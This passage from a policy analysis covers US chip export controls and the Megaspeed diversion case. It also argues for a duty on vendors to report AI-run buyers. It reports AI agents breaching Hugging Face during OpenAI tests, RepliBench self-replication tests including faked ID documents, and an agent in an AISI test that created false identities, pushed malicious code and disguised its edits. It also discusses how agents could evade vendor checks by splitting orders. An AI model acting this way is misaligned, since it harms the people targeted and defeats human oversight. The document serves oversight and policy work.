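The rule does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company can therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it, although the older controls still apply if the provider knows the work is for a weapons programme or military intelligence. The proposed customer-identification rule would apply to American providers, but it is apparently still a proposal.

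BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. It now says that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely, and that companies that broke this requirement should disclose it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The companies can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, as well as BIS's earlier support for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

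A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, which cover shipments but not suspicions. The law firms' summaries describe no duty to report a data centre that refuses to answer questions, so a seller can apparently still drop the sale without telling BIS.

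#### What happened to Red Flag 28

The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS published in January 2025 and never enforced, added a red flag for cloud providers to the official guidance. The flag applied when a provider helped train an AI model for a customer from outside a list of trusted countries and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) fell under control-list entry 4E091. BIS said it was concerned that someone would send the weights abroad without a licence and that the provider would have helped them do it.

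The November rule removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. Model weights can no longer fall under that entry, so Red Flag 28 has no practical effect, even if its text stays in the guidance. A provider that helps train a model can still violate the catch-all controls, but it no longer has to check whether the model's weights are on the control list.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, became an official Nvidia partner in 2023. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026). The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that seemed to serve customers in China.

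In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) credits the Commerce Department's monitoring with detecting suspicious activity. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, the same month BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

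Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed because the company resisted inspections of its equipment (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). If he is right, Nvidia followed BIS's recommendations by trying to inspect the equipment and treating resistance as a reason to stop. But Nvidia had been selling to Megaspeed for about a year by then, and investigators had already asked for its records. These accounts don't show whether Nvidia would have acted without that request.

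Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Huang, since a company could cooperate with government agents but resist a supplier.

#### The later shipments

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia's decision cut off the supply. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025, either from Nvidia or through other companies. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar finding by Bloomberg. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship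 to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws.

If other companies supplied the chips, the weakness was in the "no sell" list, which works only if distributors and server makers also follow it. If Nvidia shipped them itself with official permission, the government had approved sales to a company it was investigating. The joint statement mentions neither the later shipments nor any permission, so it does not show which happened.

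#### What better screening might have found

Some of the public evidence is the kind the 2025 guidance tells sellers to look for. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to trace a complicated network of companies linking Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Past investment doesn't prove that the Chinese state controlled Megaspeed when it bought chips, but an ownership check could have led Nvidia to ask about the investment.

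A US official visiting a Speedmatrix data centre found unopened boxes of Nvidia chips, according to an October 2025 New York Times report retold in Malaysiakini's *Jensen kembali terajui Nvidia, AS sekat tiga syarikat Malaysia*. Officials suspected that the chips were going on to China but had no conclusive proof. New equipment often sits in boxes for a while, so one visit could not settle the question. A second visit some months later would have been more informative, as would the electricity bills, since boxed chips use no power.

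BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about two years after the investigation began, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Until then, another supplier could have checked Megaspeed's name against the list and found nothing. BIS had to name Speedmatrix, one of the six, separately because the Affiliates Rule, which might have covered it as a subsidiary, was suspended.

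Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia says it has since set up a committee to oversee export controls. Singapore suspects that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. It therefore remains unproven that the company diverted anything.

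#### A supplier that did report

The joint statement also says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but it doesn't say how any of those investigations began. The case of Tao Jiang, the California distributor, shows a supplier's role in more detail, although he was buying photoresist, not chips. The manufacturer that reported him was suspicious partly because customs had just stopped a similar order.

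The joint statement does not say whether anyone gave Nvidia a similar warning about Megaspeed before May 2025. If nobody did, Nvidia was selling for months to a company the government already suspected. But Nvidia also had far more to lose by asking difficult questions, because Megaspeed was an official partner spending billions of dollars, while Jiang was a new customer with a single order.

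## Could vendors notice and report an AI-run buyer?

People ran Megaspeed, Broad Tech and the other buyers described so far, so a careful seller tried to work out what those people intended. A company can now hand its purchasing to an AI agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A vendor may then struggle to tell whether anyone at the company is still in charge, and no law appears to require the vendor to tell the authorities if nobody is.

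### AI buying and loss of control

Buying through an AI agent is lawful and increasingly common. Cloudflare (2026), which sells web hosting and other internet services, announced in April that agents could open an account, start a paid subscription and register a domain name for a user. A person has to accept the terms of service, but an agent can do almost everything else. According to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions found that online traffic from agents rose 450% in 2025. Visa reported its first live agent payments in Europe in July 2026 and said more than 30 banks were taking part, according to the German trade publication etailment's *Gemeinsame Prüfregeln für Shopping-Agenten angekündigt*.

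The same article cites a German retailers' association, which says an agent's order legally counts as the user's own. The vendor's customer is therefore still the person or company behind the agent. If vendors reported every order placed by software, nearly all the reports would be about ordinary customers.

A useful warning would be about an AI-run buyer, meaning an organisation in which AI systems choose and negotiate purchases without effective human direction, whoever its officers are on paper. The boundary is not sharp. An owner who sets a monthly budget and reads a spending summary still directs the company, even if she never sees individual orders. An owner who signs whatever her AI agent sends her is a harder case. If she cancels an order and the agent places it again through another company, she has clearly lost control.

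A reasonable test is whether a responsible person knows roughly what the company is buying and can stop a purchase. A vendor can't observe this directly, but it can try to reach that person and ask.

Some people want AI agents to run without human direction. The developer Sigil describes Automaton, an open-source project, as an agent that pays for its own computing and copies itself, with "No human operator required". COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis of the project, calls this claim provocative. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, describes the same idea more formally. In its example, an agent earns $5 for work such as designing a poster, spends 75 cents on running costs and launches a copy of itself on another cloud service. The figures are illustrative and don't show that an agent could support itself this way.

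### Red flags for an AI-run buyer

BIS wrote most of its red flags with human buyers in mind. One is a customer who doesn't know how a product performs but wants it anyway. This often exposes smugglers' middlemen, but an AI model may be able to answer questions about the manual better than the salesperson can. Red flags that depend on conversation will therefore become less useful, while those that depend on facts the vendor can check should remain more reliable.

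| Red flag | Value against an AI-run buyer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product or quantity does not fit the business | Still works | An agent can write a convincing plan, but the company's size and income limit what it could need |
| No physical site | Still works for equipment, less well for cloud services | Somebody has to receive a machine, but many honest online companies have no premises |
| No reachable officer with authority | Still works | A person who directs the company should know about a large order and be able to stop it |
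| Evasive answers | Weaker | An agent can answer every question promptly and in detail |
| Ignorance of the product | Weaker | A model can learn the specifications in seconds |
| Instant replies at all hours | New but weak | They show only that software is handling the order |
| The agent's named operator does not recognise the order | New and strong | The agent may be buying without permission, or somebody may have stolen its credentials |
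| A cancelled order comes back under another name | New and strong | The officer's decision may not have stopped the agent |
| Someone the company has just hired takes its identity check | New and fairly strong | A company with an active officer could normally use that officer |
| Several accounts share payment details or instructions | New but hard to see | Each vendor may hold only one of the accounts |

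The missing officer is probably the most useful sign because it relates directly to who is in charge. In its 2025 guidance for chip sellers, BIS recommends getting a signed certification with the signatory's name, title, phone number and e-mail address, and suggests checking whether the phone number matches the country where the customer is supposed to be. An agent could complete the certification correctly, and might be able to read the officer's e-mail or answer the phone with a synthetic voice. For a large order, the vendor should find the officer's contact details independently, for example in a company register, and perhaps arrange to meet in person.

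Meeting a real officer may not prove much, because someone could pay a student to act as a company's director and attend one meeting. The vendor would learn more by asking the officer to explain the order and then to change a detail, such as the delivery date. If the change goes through, the officer has at least some control.

### Compute, equipment and services

Compute vendors, such as cloud providers, can monitor a customer's usage, but a small customer may never speak to anyone there. In the system Cloudflare built with the payment company Stripe, Stripe confirms the user's identity and gives the vendor a payment token, so the AI agent never sees a card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with any one provider, enough to rent one advanced chip for about two days at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The user can raise the limit, but even at the default, an agent with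 ten providers could spend $1,000 a month.

A cloud provider is therefore unlikely to notice an AI-run buyer when the account opens. It has a better chance after a large increase in use, which gives it a natural reason to contact an officer.

Equipment is harder to buy without people. Somebody has to unload a laboratory machine, connect it to power and maintain it, and the manufacturer's technician may meet the people who use it. But a buyer can send servers directly to a rented data centre, whose staff will install them. BIS recommends asking the data centre to confirm that the end user has permission to operate there. The data centre could probably confirm this for an AI-run tenant, since it may know only that the tenant signed a lease and pays rent.

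The people on site could also be contractors who get their instructions by e-mail and have never met their employer. An equipment vendor should therefore check that the building exists and ask the people there who decides what the company does.

Service vendors are the most varied group, including contract laboratories, factories that make parts to order, recruitment agencies and company-formation agents. Some see exactly what the buyer wants. A laboratory, for example, can't run an experiment without knowing what it involves. Others do a small part of a job and never learn its purpose. Many online services now sell directly to AI agents; Stripe lists databases, web data and video generation among them.

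Services also let an AI system obtain things that normally require a human. An agent that could not pass an identity check could hire a freelancer to pass it, and an agent with no premises could pay a warehouse to accept deliveries. The freelancer and the warehouse might notice something strange, but neither would usually have a compliance department. A rule for everyone who accepts paid work online would be unmanageable, so a duty on service vendors would need to target a few types of service.

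### An order from a logistics company

Suppose a Dutch logistics company with 60 trucks uses an AI system to plan routes, negotiate with suppliers and pay bills. It rents eight advanced chips from a cloud provider. One night the system asks for 400 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.7 million (400 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2).

The provider asks why the company needs so many chips. The company replies within seconds with a 12-page plan for a model that forecasts deliveries. The plan is well written and answers every technical question, so the company is neither evasive nor ignorant.

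The provider then compares the order with the size of the business. If each of the company's 60 trucks brings in $200,000 a year, its annual revenue is $12 million. At a 5% profit margin, its annual profit would be $600,000, and the order would cost nearly three times that. A forecasting model for 60 trucks also should not need 50 times the company's current computing power. The plan does not explain this, so the provider finds the managing director's number in an old contract and calls her.

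She might know all about the order. Perhaps an investor is paying the company to develop software for other logistics firms, and she can provide the investment agreement. The provider can then accept the order, even though an AI system wrote the plan and negotiated the price.

She might instead be surprised and cancel it. The system may have misread its instructions, or somebody may have set its budget too high. If the cancellation works, people still direct the company, the phone call has saved it a lot of money, and the provider would have little to report.

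It is worrying if the provider can't find anyone who knows about the order and has the authority to stop it. The director may have left months ago while the system kept sending messages in her name. Or she may cancel the order, and the next day a new company may ask for 400 chips using the same files and payment account. A human fraudster could do the same things, so the provider can't be sure that an AI system is running either company. But it has good reason to refuse the order and warn somebody.

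### What AI agents have done so far

There is some evidence on whether AI agents could pass a vendor's checks and whether outsiders could notice them. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, including buying computing power. *RepliBench* reports that the models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing suitable servers and paying in cryptocurrency. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

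All seven models failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity document that would fool a simple checking system. Some made crude identity cards with basic drawing software. AISI expected performance to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test.

Later results show rapid improvement. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 types of task, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. But AISI stressed that the tasks were simplified and that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The success rate also combines different types of task, so it doesn't show how often the models passed the identity check. Models have improved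 a lot since summer 2025, so a vendor should not rely on a photograph of an identity card to keep them out.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows that a target can notice AI agents without knowing whose they are. Fortune (2026) described it as the first significant hack by autonomous AI. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had detected it partly with its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

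The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability and had not meant them to attack anyone. OpenAI found evidence of the connection on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and announced it the next day. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them, a match neither company could have made alone. In June, OpenAI had also received an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop the test.

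The people responsible for an AI system may know less about what it is doing than an outsider. A vendor's call to a company about a strange order could be the company's first sign that something has gone wrong.

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several false identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide which code to accept. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

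The maintainers rejected the code anyway. SC Media reports that one person ran it in an isolated environment, evaluated it with the help of an AI model, and confirmed that it was malicious. This was a better check than reading the agent's explanations. AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It also warned that the tests were unusual because it had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

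None of these was a purchase. The RepliBench tasks used simulated services where possible, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's exposed credentials, and the agent in AISI's test asked the maintainers to accept code. The incidents show that people can notice hostile behaviour by AI agents, but a customer that orders ordinary products and pays on time would give a vendor much less reason to look.

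### Schemes that identify agents

Payment companies are developing ways for merchants to recognise legitimate agents. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, and Ant International, a Singapore-based payments group, introduced the Agentic Mobile Protocol in April. *Know your merchant in agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) explains that Visa's system adds a cryptographic signature, which the merchant can check, to the agent's web requests. A separate Google system uses signed mandates that limit what an agent can spend.

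In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant said they would work on a common framework called "Know Your Agent", according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* (2026). The name comes from the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks carry out. According to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, the framework would link each agent to a validated operator, which could be a cardholder or an organisation. The companies would also agree on certification requirements and monitor agents continuously.

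As of September, this was mostly a plan. etailment points out that the companies had not announced a timetable, technical specifications or a body to certify agents, or addressed who would be liable for mistaken purchases. Ant's own system was further along. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that ten digital wallets were adding the system, which gives each agent a trust rating.

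These schemes would help a vendor with the simplest problem, finding out who is supposed to be responsible for an agent. If the logistics company's agent carried a valid credential, the cloud provider would know whom to call and could check whether the order exceeded the agent's spending limit.

But the schemes are designed to show that an agent acts for a particular user, and an AI-run company would be a legitimate user. The credential would correctly identify the logistics company as the agent's user, even if nobody there was directing the agent. If the AI also controlled the company's signing keys, it could approve its own spending limit. The card schemes are also mainly for consumer shopping, whereas a company might pay for $1.7 million of computing power by bank transfer.

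Other tools try to confirm that a person is involved. PYMNTS's *Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) describes a tool from the identity-checking company Sumsub that assesses how risky an agent's activity is. In high-risk cases, it can ask for a "liveness test" to check that a real, authorised person is present. Sumsub has since worked with Sumvin on a credential that an agent can carry from one vendor to another, according to The Paypers' *Sumsub, Sumvin partner on AI agent identity checks*. A liveness test at the time of a large order would be more useful than one when the account opened, because the person who opened it may have left. Even then, the test can't show that the person present understands the order.

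Some payment systems are designed to require less information from buyers. Fachler, writing for the foundation behind the Stellar blockchain, explains how an agent can use a protocol called x402 to buy computing or data without an account. The agent sends a request, the vendor's server replies with a price, and the agent authorises a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value usually follows the dollar. The vendor may see only a wallet address and an amount. This is convenient for purchases of a few cents, but a vendor that accepted large orders this way would have no one to contact about them.

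### The legal gap

Export law gives sellers prohibited end uses to look for, such as uranium enrichment, but there appears to be no equivalent for an AI-run buyer. No export rule described so far treats a lack of human direction as a prohibited end use or an AI-run company as a prohibited end user.

Suppose the logistics company orders 400 chips for its own servers instead of renting them. BIS warns chip sellers about logistics companies that appear as the final recipient of large orders, because such companies don't normally need many advanced chips. The seller would have to inquire. But if it finds that the servers will stay in a Dutch data centre and that nothing connects them to a weapons programme or a restricted user, it has resolved the export red flag. The seller could then ship the chips even if it had discovered that nobody at the logistics company knew about the order.

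Using a false identity document to open an account is usually fraud, and an American bank that suspects a crime may have to report the payment. Rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would require cloud providers to identify a company's owners, but not to check whether the owners still direct it. An AI-run buyer with real owners, genuine documents and enough money could pass all these checks.

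A vendor can still refuse the order or contact the authorities voluntarily. But it may not know which agency to contact, and its contract may require it to keep the customer's information confidential. It also has no legal reason to ask questions. Exporters risk a penalty for self-blinding, but a vendor that avoids learning who directs its customers apparently breaks no rule unless another law applies.

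### What a reporting duty would need

#### A trigger

A rule that told vendors to report "uncontrolled AI" would be too vague, because a salesperson can't judge how much control a director has over a computer system. The trigger should be something the vendor can establish. For example, the rule could require vendors to confirm large orders with a named officer of the buyer, using contact details they found independently. A vendor would report the buyer if no officer with authority confirmed the order within a set time, or if the vendor had specific evidence that the confirmation was false.

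The duty to call would have to come with the duty to report, or vendors could avoid paperwork by never asking who was in charge. The duty to report should also cover orders the vendor refuses, since the buyer may go to a competitor next.

#### A size threshold

For compute, the threshold should account for both the number of chips and how long the customer uses them, which the November 2026 export rule does not. A simple way to do this is to set the threshold by spending over 30 days. At $2 per chip-hour, a $100,000 threshold would cover customers that run about 70 or more chips continuously. The logistics company's eight chips would cost about $11,500, well below the threshold, while 400 chips would cost $576,000.

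A limit this high would miss small AI-run buyers, because running a few copies of a model takes far less computing power than training a new one. But a much lower limit would require vendors to call thousands of ordinary software companies.

Price is a poor guide to the risk posed by equipment and services, since a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic DNA could matter more than a million dollars' worth of office furniture. Governments could instead list a few sensitive categories, such as DNA synthesis equipment, contract laboratory work and the manufacture of controlled parts, and set a separate threshold for each.

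#### Somebody to receive the reports

Vendors need one place to send their reports, with staff who can act on them. BIS knows how to investigate suspicious buyers, but its agents already have too many cases, and many AI-run buyers would not be involved in exports. AISI understands the technology but is mainly a testing and research body. The police can investigate fraud, but a local police station would struggle to handle a report that a logistics company seems to have no humans in charge.

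Whichever agency a government chose would need to compare reports from different vendors and contact AI developers quickly. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies identified the source by comparing their evidence. Reports would be much less useful if they were scattered among local offices, as American drug distributors' reports were for years.

#### Legal protection

The law would have to protect vendors that report in good faith from lawsuits for defamation or breach of confidence. It should also limit what the agency can do with the information, so that a report about an unanswered phone call doesn't lead to a general investigation of the buyer's taxes.

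The bank rules forbid telling a customer about a report. They are a poor model here because a vendor that suspects an AI-run buyer has to speak to the buying company's officers, who may be the only people able to stop the system. The law could let the vendor contact the officers freely about the order but forbid it to discuss any report with the purchasing agent. A phone call or visit would be safer than an e-mail, which the agent might read first.

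#### Reach across borders

An agent could easily avoid a duty in one country if it could rent the same chips from a provider in another. The United States has some influence abroad because its export rules can still apply to American chips in foreign data centres. It could make the officer check and the report a condition of supplying those chips. Foreign governments would probably dislike this, and might prefer to receive the reports themselves and share them.

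No country has similar leverage over services, because an AI agent can hire a freelancer or a small laboratory almost anywhere. Governments could start by agreeing on contact points, as EU countries have for explosives, and exchanging the most serious reports.

### The case for a duty

Any AI system that operates without human direction must get computing power from somebody. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that a capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to keep its access to computing, money and credentials because it needs them to reach the objective, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile. If this is right, vendors' orders are a sensible place to look for AI systems that have escaped control, just as a gauge manufacturer's orders are a good place to look for enrichment programmes.

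Vendors may also notice before anyone else. OpenAI had security staff and monitoring tools, yet it found the connection to Hugging Face only after the victim had published its disclosure. A small company that leaves its purchasing to an AI system will probably monitor that system far less closely, but its cloud provider has good reason to measure how much computing power the company uses.

As with exports, a vendor that refuses an order without reporting it leaves the buyer free to try another vendor, and an AI agent could do so within seconds and with a better explanation. A duty to report would let others act on the refusal. It would also protect careful vendors from losing business to competitors that ask no questions, at least where the duty applied.

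The main weakness in this argument is that the agents in the known incidents did not buy what they needed. They used exposed credentials and security flaws, which customer checks would not have revealed. An AI system that operated for months might eventually have to pay for computing, because owners can cut off stolen access once they discover the theft, but this is a guess. There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI-run buyer making a large purchase, and a reporting duty created now might produce no real reports for years.

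Given this uncertainty, a small duty makes more sense than a broad one. Many vendors would phone a buyer about an order worth more than $100,000 anyway, to avoid an unpaid bill, so a government could require the call without adding much work and learn how often nobody answers.

### Objections and replies

#### Privacy

Vendors would have to collect more personal information and sometimes pass it to the government, even though the buyer had broken no law. Some customers have good reasons to avoid this, such as a human rights group that rents servers to analyse evidence against a powerful government. An officer who is deaf or doesn't speak the vendor's language may rely on an AI system to communicate, and a badly designed check could wrongly flag that officer as absent.

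A high threshold would exclude most people, and the vendor would not need to read anyone's files. Officers could choose how to confirm an order, for example through a lawyer or at a meeting with an interpreter. The government could delete reports that led nowhere after a year or two. These limits would reduce the harm to privacy, but they would not help a customer who distrusts the government receiving the reports.

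#### False alarms

Honest agents already look suspicious to many security systems. PYMNTS notes that they work continuously and keep retrying until they complete a purchase, as automated attacks do. PYMNTS's *How to Prepare for Agentic Commerce Without Breaking Digital Identity* (2026) adds that larger organisations tend to make more mistakes, both blocking helpful agents and admitting hostile ones. AI-run buyers are probably very rare, so even if a test were accurate, most of the companies it flagged would be innocent.

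This objection is strong against any rule based on how an agent behaves. It is weaker against a rule that applies when the vendor can't reach an officer, because an honest company can fix the problem by returning a call. The vendor could try several officers over a few days before reporting. Vendors would still report some innocent companies, especially small ones whose only director was ill or travelling, so a report should lead to another attempt at contact before anyone freezes an account.

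#### Split purchases

An agent could rent 40 chips from each of ten providers. At $2 per chip-hour, each provider would earn $57,600 in 30 days, which is below the $100,000 limit, so none would have to call anyone. The AISI incident suggests this is realistic, because the agent created several identities, considered adopting a new one after the challenge, and left instructions that other agents used to take over its accounts.

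Splitting an order would be a problem for training a large model, which works best when the chips are close together with very fast connections. Ten small groups of chips in different data centres would be a poor substitute for one large group. But a system that only needed to run copies of itself could spread them easily. Payment firms might notice one account paying ten cloud providers. The government could ask them to watch for this, but that would mean monitoring many ordinary companies that use several providers.

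#### Unregulated sellers

A duty would not cover every vendor, and some of those left out want customers with no human operator. Sigil has been buying servers for Conway Cloud, a service connected to the Automaton project. If responsible providers made telephone calls and Conway Cloud did not, an AI-run buyer would have a reason to choose it.

Such a seller still has to buy servers, rent space and pay for electricity and an internet connection. Governments could require these suppliers to ask how the seller checks its customers, as the November 2026 rule requires chip exporters to ask data centres. This would work best for large groups of advanced chips, which come from few manufacturers. It would do little about someone who rented out a dozen second-hand servers, so a determined AI-run buyer could probably still find a small amount of computing power from a seller who didn't care who was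 in charge.
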